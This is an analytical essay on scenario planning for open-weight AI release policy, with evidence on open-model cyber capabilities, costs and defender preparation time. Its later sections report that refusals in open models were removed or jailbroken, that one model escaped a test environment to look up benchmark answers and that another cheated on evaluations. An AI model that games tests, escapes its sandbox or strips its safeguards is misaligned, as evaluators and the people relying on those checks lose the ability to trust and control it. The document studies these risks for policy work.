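The team needs a specific decision to know what to look into, and "the future of open models" is only a topic. One such decision is whether developers should have to pass a government test before publishing a model that can find software flaws unaided. How soon a foreign developer would publish an equal model matters a great deal to the answer, while unemployment hardly matters.

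Both organisations were writing for policymakers in many fields, so neither started from a question this narrow. The Government Office for Science tells policy teams to use its scenarios as a common baseline and write narrower stories of their own.

The horizon has to be long enough for the policy to take effect. If a law needs two years to pass and a third to come into force, a two-year scenario cannot test it. Long horizons are difficult because AI changes quickly, so the UK scenarios describe what AI can do relative to people in 2030 rather than track individual models.

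They also assume no intervention by the UK government in any scenario. This is a good rule for anyone testing a policy, because nobody can test whether licensing works using a scenario that already includes a working licensing scheme.

### List the drivers, then cut the list

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidate parameters, its term for drivers. Each had to be able to change a major decision, such as where governments direct AI investment. Because 25 yes-or-no parameters have more than 33 million (2²⁵) combinations, the team cut the list to nine.

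The team narrowed the list by asking where each candidate sits in the chain of cause and effect. It dropped a global recession as too far "upstream", because a recession matters mainly through its effect on AI funding, and job losses as too far "downstream", because they follow largely from how autonomous AI becomes. The team wanted the remaining nine to be as independent of each other as possible.

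| Parameter | What counts as "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | Agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
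| Scalable alignment | Developers have a method that gives AI their own goals, even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP |
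| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have launched projects worth over $10 billion to beat the other |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced development |

The second column lets two people who disagree about AI still agree on whether something has happened. "Powerful" alone would not do that.

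The threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations in training) is a hundred times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Running at full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. The centre assumed that the largest training run of 2024, for xAI's Grok 3, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so its threshold was a little over twice the record at the time.

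That definition works for a general study but poorly for one about open models. Like the EU's limit, it relies on computation, which is only a rough guide to danger, so a downloadable model could write working exploits and still count as "no". It also ignores the lag between open and closed models, since a model over the threshold might be a week behind the best closed model or two years behind. A team working on release policy would do better to use that lag and what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, though both are harder to measure than a count of operations.

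The Government Office for Science uses six drivers and scores each from 1 to 5. One driver, "distribution and model access", combines the performance of open models with prices and the number of companies and countries at the frontier. This makes some scenarios hard to score. For example, a world where twenty closed developers compete on price and nobody publishes good weights could be a 2 or a 4.

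### Combine the drivers and remove combinations

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. That is too many to judge one at a time, so the Centre for Future Generations looked at pairs and triplets of values. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, and ruling out one triplet removes an eighth.

The centre gives four rules:

- **No clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead, unless there is a multilateral agreement.** An American developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone while America is less than a year ahead of China.
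- **No escalating US-China rivalry without automated AI research.** The team thought governments would not make AI a top security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring.
- **No futures that lack both automated research and scalable alignment.** Alignment is a less pressing concern when AI is weaker.
- **No powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** The team considered such futures less relevant to policy.

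Of the four rules, only the one about the front-runner removes a contradiction. The rule about rivalry is a guess about politics, and the other two remove futures that could happen.

It is possible to work out how much the rules remove. They involve three separate groups of parameters. The pair about open models and guardrails keeps 3 of its 4 combinations, the triplet about the front-runner keeps 7 of 8, and the remaining rules, which share the parameter for automated research, keep 5 of 8. Useful agents can be "yes" or "no" in every case. That leaves

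3 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 210 combinations.

The team then grouped the remaining combinations, about 210, into ten initial narratives by asking which differences would matter to a decision maker. Most of the narrowing therefore came from judgement about which futures resemble each other. This is probably unavoidable, but starting from 512 combinations can make the set look more systematic than it is.

The first UK set, from 2023, was narrowed down in a similar way. It had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

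### The future that went missing

The rule about open models matters most for release policy. The Centre for Future Generations left out scenarios in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse scenarios are more relevant to "anticipatory governance and policy decisions" and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought the excluded scenarios were unlikely.

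Suppose a ministry tests a ban on publishing powerful weights against a set of scenarios in which powerful open models always come with large-scale misuse. In scenarios with such models, the ban appears to prevent a disaster. In the rest, it has nothing to stop and appears to do almost no harm. The ministry can't find out that the ban would be a mistake, because the set leaves out futures in which clinics run strong models on their own machines, small countries adapt them to their languages, and attacks stay at a level that defenders can handle. A ban would prevent those beneficial uses, and the ministry can't use the set to estimate how much would be lost.

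The closest example of a scenario in which open models turn out well is "A bright winter", an ending in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. Open models keep prices low, while large companies and essential services withstand a rise in cybercrime. But AI progress has stalled by then, and the open models mentioned are mostly older or smaller, so the ending shows only that weak open models can be harmless, which few people dispute.

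In their later paper on open-weight policy, Özcan and colleagues say they want to secure open innovation, not restrict it. The gap in the scenarios has the same effect whatever their intentions, and it carries over to later work. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* uses the five scenarios to identify twenty robust policy options for Europe, and warns against betting heavily on one outcome. But a policy that does well in all five scenarios can still do badly in a future that the team excluded beforehand.

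The choice of parameters causes part of the problem. "Guardrails against misuse" covers closed models and biological design tools, so none of the nine parameters records whether people misuse open models on a large scale. The centre also writes the excluded pair as open models "1" and guardrails "0", but by its own definitions "0" means weak guardrails, the opposite of what it describes in the text. Adding a separate parameter for whether society's defences hold would have doubled the number of combinations to 1,024, but it would have put the missing future on the list, and someone would have had to justify deleting it.

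The UK set has a milder form of the same gap. Higher scores mean wider access and better security.

| UK scenario | Distribution and access | Security | Open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 | Gap has narrowed, and defences generally keep pace |
| Open Frontier | 5 | 2 | Close to closed models, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Gap has partly narrowed, and defensive AI stops most large-scale threats |
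| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 | About 18 months behind, but still a significant help to attackers |

In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, the United States controls access to the leading systems, and both access and security are poor. No scenario combines a score of 5 for access with good security. Open Frontier also assumes that AI progress slows after 2028, so the set has no scenario in which progress stays fast and open models keep up. That omission is awkward at the end of 2026, when progress is fast and the gap by Raschka's index is 93 days. A department that uses the UK set for release policy should add both missing scenarios.

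### Write the stories

The Centre for Future Generations wrote each scenario out period by period, because an official can't see from a row of yes-or-no answers who does what, or when. Stories with the same early events share their opening text up to the point where they diverge, which makes that point easy to find. The finished set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) with two endings each.

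"Decentralised mayhem", the other ending of Plateau, is about open-weight misuse. A closed developer builds a much more reliable agent in 2027. Four months later OmniAI, a fictional American company, publishes the weights of a model that rivals it. OmniAI does not release the software that turns the model into a dependable agent, and it adds a new safeguard against malicious fine-tuning. Volunteers soon write their own agent software, but the safeguard holds until December, when a research collective breaks it without making the model any worse. OmniAI urges everyone to upgrade their security, but few do. Ransomware then hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments. In 2028 the US, EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but copies without the safeguard are already everywhere, and small businesses end up paying closed developers for protection.

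The story shows an order of events, which the 512 combinations could not. Its defenders had some preparation time (the part of the lag they can use before a capability is available without safeguards), but they wasted it. A reader can ask what a government should have done in those months, and whether an earlier ban would have helped if another country's developer had published instead.

When a scenario has no powerful open models, the centre explains why in a sentence or two, which prevents a good deal of argument later.

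Neither organisation gives probabilities. The centre considered doing so but decided that readers should study each future and the decisions leading to it, without asking which was more likely. This keeps meetings from turning into arguments over percentages. But anyone weighing an expensive policy needs probabilities, since a ban might be justified if the mayhem story has a 40% chance of happening but not if it has a 1% chance. Without them, readers will make their own guesses and may give too much weight to the most vivid story.

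### Have outsiders attack them, and set a date for revision

The Centre for Future Generations says it consulted 20 experts. Its published list has 18 names, including three of its own senior fellows and two people who co-wrote AI 2027, a rival scenario. The experts commented on drafts in writing and in discussions, and the Centre asked specialists about their own fields.

The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Reviewers argued that rival powers might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, so Arms Race now has one ending of each kind.

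The centre excluded people with direct industry ties, to avoid commercial influence. Doing the same for scenarios about open models would be a mistake, because it would exclude everyone who publishes weights professionally. The group writing these scenarios needs at least one open-weight developer and someone who depends on open models, as well as people who defend hospitals or track criminal hackers. Officials can also test a scenario by role-playing it.

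Scenarios go out of date quickly. The centre warns that the situation can change substantially in one or two months, and it had to rework an ending of Take-off after DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open models. The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. A team working on open models should schedule the next revision when it publishes, perhaps for six months later, and agree on events that would bring it forward, such as a sharp fall in the lag.

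### Three methods compared

The procedure above uses **morphological analysis**, which means combining many drivers systematically and then removing combinations. There are two common alternatives.

In a **two-axis matrix**, the team draws two drivers as crossed axes and writes one story for each quadrant. For open models, the axes might be the lag (short or long) and society's defences (weak or strong). A **single detailed narrative** follows one possible future step by step, with named actors and dates.

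| Method | What it shows | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-axis matrix | How two drivers interact, in a picture people remember | Every driver that is not on an axis |
| Morphological analysis | The full range of combinations, and which ones the team removed | Timing, and the judgement used to group hundreds of combinations into a few stories |
| Single detailed narrative | Order of events, incentives, and gaps in a plan | Other possible futures, and which details the conclusion depends on |

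Teams often combine methods. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios by morphological analysis but presents them on two axes, one for how fast AI improves and one for how concentrated its development is. The Centre acknowledges that the axes are loosely defined and the positions approximate. Open weights were one of the nine parameters in the analysis, but neither axis shows them. The concentration axis is a poor substitute, because development spread across a dozen closed companies is also decentralised.

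Morphological analysis is the safest way to choose scenarios for a release decision, because the team has to be open about any inconvenient scenarios it removes. A matrix is better for a ten-minute briefing. A single narrative is the most persuasive of the three methods, but also the easiest to get wrong.

### AI 2027 and the missing open models

The best-known single narrative is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published in 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research, and an American company and a Chinese one race towards superintelligence. The story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

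Andrew Dickson, an AI researcher, objected that open models play no part in the scenario. He found only one passing mention of open source, as a topic activists discuss. He argued that if open models stay about a year behind, whatever frightens the fictional company's staff in early 2028 will be available to anyone in early 2029, including people who would deliberately run it without safeguards. He thought the slowdown ending might be more dangerous in this respect, because the world would wait longer for advanced AI that could police the misuse.

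Kokotajlo replied that a year is so long during an explosion of AI progress that open models become irrelevant. In his view, a minor lab might release an equivalent of the early-2027 model in 2028, but by then governments would have superintelligent systems able to find a terrorist group and limit the damage. For the years before that, he thought open models were too weak to build a supervirus alone and that few groups wanted one. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him ten groups that wanted to build one and lacked only the know-how. He was not confident about any of this, and said that space had been short and that Dickson should write a counter-scenario.

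This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on AI progress being explosive. If progress is merely fast, a year-old capability is still dangerous and nobody has superintelligent AI to police it. The answer also depends on how far open models lag behind the leading ones. Both men were arguing about a lag of roughly a year. A three-month lag is harder to dismiss, although Raschka's figure compares released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. The bigger fault was leaving the reasoning out of the story, because readers could not tell whether open models had been considered or forgotten.

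Dickson has since made the same complaint about Dario Amodei. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he notes that Amodei's nearly 20,000-word essay on the risks of the next few years never mentions open models.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its central proposal as slowing research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The plan also bans further advanced open-weight models. A critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the ban would force people to run advanced AI on computers that governments can monitor. A co-author of the plan replied that it "would still work OK without the open-weights ban".

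For someone who cares about open models, the ban may be the most important line in the plan, yet the reply to a critic describes it as dispensable. A story presents every detail as equally firm, whether or not the plan needs it.

Séb Krier, who once worked on AI for the UK government, objects to the format more broadly. He thinks it is easy to design a story that favours a chosen outcome, and that such stories mix description, prediction and advice until the detail creates a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that, by contrast, the project team kept finding that ideas they liked were inconsistent with other parts of the story, and had to choose between them. It concedes that mixing is an inherent difficulty of the format, which the team tried to reduce by publishing a separate list of assumptions.

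### Scenario scrutiny

The same team has proposed a more modest use for detailed stories. In the AI Futures Project's October 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo argue that anyone who proposes a policy should write a plausible, concrete story in which it makes the world better. If the proposer can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw. Unlike scenario planning, which explores what might happen, this method tests one particular plan.

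The essay lists six weaknesses that this can expose. The table applies them to invented proposals about open models.

| Weakness | Proposal | Question that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applause line with no content | "Support responsible openness" | Which models may a developer publish next March, and who decides? |
| Bad analogy | "Many eyes will find the flaws, as with open-source software" | Once someone finds a flaw, can anyone fix it in trillions of trained numbers? |
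| Unexamined consequences | "Delay dangerous releases by six months" | What do hospitals do in those six months? |
| Ignored incentives | "Ask all developers to withhold models above a threshold" | Why would a developer in second place agree? |
| Inconsistency | "Make hosts remove stripped models, but let them keep no records of uploads" | How does a host find the copies? |
| Missing the main problem | "Make developers liable for misuse" | Whom does the victim sue if nobody can trace the model or its user? |

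Building a scenario mostly means asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. The world is in equilibrium if each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

In one scenario, a country bans the publication of models that can write exploits, and domestic developers comply. Three months later, a foreign developer, who gains users by publishing, releases an equally capable model, and domestic companies and criminals both download it. The ban has delayed access by three months. The scenario writer now has to say who used that time and for what. If nobody did, the proposal needs a patching programme with money and staff before it is worth anything. A proposal to publish freely and rely on defenders raises the same question, but gives defenders less time.

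In their own plan, Turner and Kokotajlo wanted the US and China to agree on a pause, but then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They put a crash programme for verification earlier in the scenario, and it became one of their current policy priorities.

The incentives test has a limit, as a reader of the essay pointed out, because leaders also act on pride or whim. The authors accept that actors don't always behave optimally, but want the story to explain why when they don't. *Introducing Plan A* explains that in AI 2040 the US government chooses well and everyone else follows their incentives. A ministry can use the same rule by giving itself the policy it wants to test and making no other actor unusually wise or generous.

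Passing the test does not make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares the scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with a bid. A client should demand one, but shouldn't award the contract just because it exists. The project also warns that describing a future in detail makes it seem more likely than it is, because people judge events to be more probable when they can easily imagine them. For a small policy, such as a labelling rule for hosting platforms, it suggests finding a story in which the policy changes the outcome, then asking how contrived that story had to be.

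## The uncertainties that matter most and the evidence on each

Five factors matter most to whether a policy on open-weight models works: the open-closed lag (how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's capability), the cost of running capable models, the durability of safeguards, the balance between attackers and defenders, and whether leading developers keep publishing weights. Testers have measured the lag and the cost fairly well. Claims about the balance between attackers and defenders still rest mostly on argument.

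Nearly all the good measurements concern cybersecurity, because a computer can check whether a model broke into a system. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. The ranges in the table are judgements based on the evidence below, for scenarios that run to the end of 2027.

| Driver | Range to use in scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Open-closed lag in cyber skills | 3 to 10 months, plus one scenario in which it is much longer |
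| Cost of running an open model | 2 to 70 times cheaper than the closed model it matches |
| Durability of safeguards | Refusals last from no time at all to a few days. Filtering the training data does little against hacking but may last in biology |
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders stay ahead where software updates itself, and attackers gain for months where it does not |
| Publication of weights | Anything from publication within weeks, as now, to Chinese developers withholding their best models |

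### How far open models lag behind

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking codes. AISI grades the tasks by the expertise they require: 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

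The other part used simulated networks. AISI gives detailed results for one of them, The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

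AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

The study has several limits, most of which AISI states itself:

- AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.
- The simulated networks have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.
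- AISI used only a few networks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks.
- When a model stalls, testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost its way in a long plan.
- The results say nothing about biology or any other field.
- They could not show whether open models would repeat the leap that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a few days before the company was due to publish the weights. Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and asks it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for each. The table combines the results in CAISI (2026) with two figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a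 wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes call the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests and estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the last column doesn't show what a customer could get from those models.

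Kimi K3 was much closer to American models on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have taught it little about exploits. If that was the obstacle, Moonshot overcame it with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months later. That model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own exploit test, against 33.3% for Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

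Other ways of measuring the lag give similar figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general capability from January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, close to the 93 days on the index that Raschka uses. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, on Epoch AI's index for cyber skills alone, GLM-5.3 scored at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

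All these figures compare models that the public or outside testers can use. Companies also have stronger models they have not released, and a capability that appears first in one of those takes longer to reach open weights than the figures suggest. Defenders can use that extra time only if the company tells them about the capability.

### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

At attacking networks, an open model almost certainly has. At writing exploits, the evidence conflicts.

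AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the open model with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which came out in June. AISI used three new networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each:

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
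| --- | --- | --- |
| Company network with antivirus, attacker starts inside (23 steps) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Similar network with fewer weaknesses, attacker starts outside (23 steps) | Finished 1 of 10 | Best attempt reached step 21 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

There were too few attempts to tell which of the two is better. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) rates Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview, so an open model as capable as Mythos 5 should be at least as good as Mythos Preview at this kind of attack. Moonshot published the weights in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

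By then, closed frontier models had become more capable. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

AISI did not test exploit writing in December, and the main evidence on it concerns GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done for Anthropic, which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits on its own. GLM-5.3's weights came out five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so its findings need an independent check. Epoch AI's cyber index gives a less alarming result. It places GLM-5.3, announced in August, six to seven months behind the leading models, which puts it level with those of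 January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

GLM-5.3's scores may also be too high. The security firm Irregular caught it cheating to get correct answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Kimi K3 got out of a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. (A model that breaks out of its test has shown some hacking skill, though not the skill the test was meant to measure.)

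Open models caught up faster than the old trend implied. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploit writing (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), so an open model 4 to 7 months behind the trend would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it at the old pace. The estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that a large advance in closed models will give defenders extra time.

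### What it costs to run a capable model

Cost determines how many people can use a capability and how often they can try. AISI's July study gives the clearest cost comparison, based on the developers' advertised prices.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-length attempt at a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
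| Short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The savings range from a factor of about 2 to about 70. V4-Pro is the cheapest by far, but it did worst on The Last Ones, so its low cost per attempt may not mean a low cost per success. AISI warns that real costs may differ from the table because it ran the open models through other hosts.

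By December, a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on one of AISI's harder networks cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts on the easiest of these networks. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $140 on that network and about $420 on the one it beat only once. Both figures are far less than a criminal would pay a skilled person.

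Real software is harder to attack, and the cost can vary widely between similar products. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read the files of anyone who visited it with Firefox. The computing power cost about $1,000. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news item on the study.

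These prices cover only computing. An attacker also has to choose targets, stay hidden and turn access into money. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, almost three times as many as Ergo, and few people can run it at home, so most attackers would have to rent it from a host, which could notice what they are doing.

Low prices matter most to attackers who can fail without anyone noticing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own machine can make that many tries unnoticed, but someone attacking a bank's live systems would probably set off an alarm long before the last one.

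### How long safeguards last

Trained refusals hardly last. Wallace and colleagues tested this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss. They played a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and was about as capable as the original. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

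The extra training improved the model's performance in biology. The modified model slightly beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on one internal test but scored lower on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, and these results contributed to the decision to publish.

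The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and no model finished any of the simulated networks without hints. The modified model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as mismanaging its time or giving up on a good idea too soon. That finding is now out of date because AI agents have become much better at long tasks since 2025, so a developer can't assume that last year's test still shows what an attacker could do.

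**Filtering the training data** lasts longer, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK institute and Oxford trained several small models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without dual-use biology. They used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents. For one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. For another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models were no worse at anything else the team tested.

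The team then tried to train the missing biology knowledge back into the models. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps, often far fewer. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text.

There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. First, the models had 6.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as today's leading open models, and even the unfiltered one scored only about half on the biology test, where guessing would score a quarter. Second, the 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the text used in the models' initial training, so a determined attacker could train them on more. Third, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A different defence helped with that, but no combination of defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both trained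 the model further and supplied information in the prompt.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained on the full datasets. Half the text may be enough for a model to learn from, in which case a filter has to remove nearly everything on a subject to work.

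Newer evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training before publishing it. Constantin reports that the released version solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. Filtering therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, while the new training as a whole raised it by almost 48 points over Kimi K3's. Moonshot built the model by training Kimi K3 further, so any hacking ability Kimi K3 already had presumably remained. The result also fits the suspicion that hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

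Some leading open models were released with few safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks in December. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. For a hacking scenario, the safest assumption is that an open model's full capability is available to everyone on the day its weights are released.

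### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have used AI to find many software flaws. Partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Such counts are a poor measure of whether defenders are ahead of attackers. They rose partly because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. They also don't measure how many flaws remain. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Curl may now be nearly free of flaws, or Mythos Preview may have been no better than earlier tools at finding those that remained.

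Epoch AI distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it. Older and smaller models were already quite good at finding flaws, and the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of those Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview's big advance was in exploiting them. An open model with that skill gives attackers an ability they lacked. Defenders gain less from it, although a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms.

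The Firefox experiment shows how attackers can benefit from the defenders' own work. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes changes to its code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser and the later public changes. The model identified which changes were security fixes, used them to locate the flaws, and built an attack on the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each. It also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

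Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made the best-known case for calm. In early October he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and that there was little sign of unusual harm more than a month after its weights came out. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. He adds that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a page containing it.

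As Lambert says, the worst warnings have not come true so far. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent five months using closed models to help fix flaws, so its quiet first weeks are weak evidence of what an open release in April would have done. If anything, they suggest the head start was useful. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice attacks.

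The most useful number for scenarios is how long users take to install a fix compared with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. Attackers may now need only a day or two. A phone that updates itself overnight can nearly keep up, but a hospital scanner that a technician has to update by hand can't.

### How much preparation time is left

Defenders spend part of the lag on routine steps, so a simple estimate of their preparation time is

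preparation time = lag − (time to gain access + time to find flaws + time to distribute fixes + time to install them).

The table shows the results for lags of 4 and 7 months, the two ends of AISI's range, using 30-day months. All other inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the result varies between users. The hospital updates its software twice a year, so it waits an average of 90 days for the next update.

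| Days | Browser that updates itself | Ordinary company | Hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software maker gains access to the closed model (assumed) | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Software maker finds flaws and writes fixes (assumed) | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Software maker distributes fixes (assumed) | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| User installs fixes (assumed) | 14 | 30 | 90 |
| Total time needed | 80 | 150 | 210 |
| **Preparation time with a 4-month lag** | **40** | **−30** | **−90** |
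| **Preparation time with a 7-month lag** | **130** | **60** | **0** |

A negative number means that the open model arrives before the defender has finished. With a 4-month lag, the ordinary company is exposed for one month and the hospital for three. With a 7-month lag, the hospital finishes on average on the day the open model comes out, but a hospital that has just missed an update waits 180 days for the next one and is still exposed for three months.

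Shortening any step by a month helps as much as lengthening the lag by a month. If the hospital installed fixes within 30 days, it would gain 60 days, the same as if every capable open model were delayed by two months. A health ministry can act on its own to speed up the installation of fixes.

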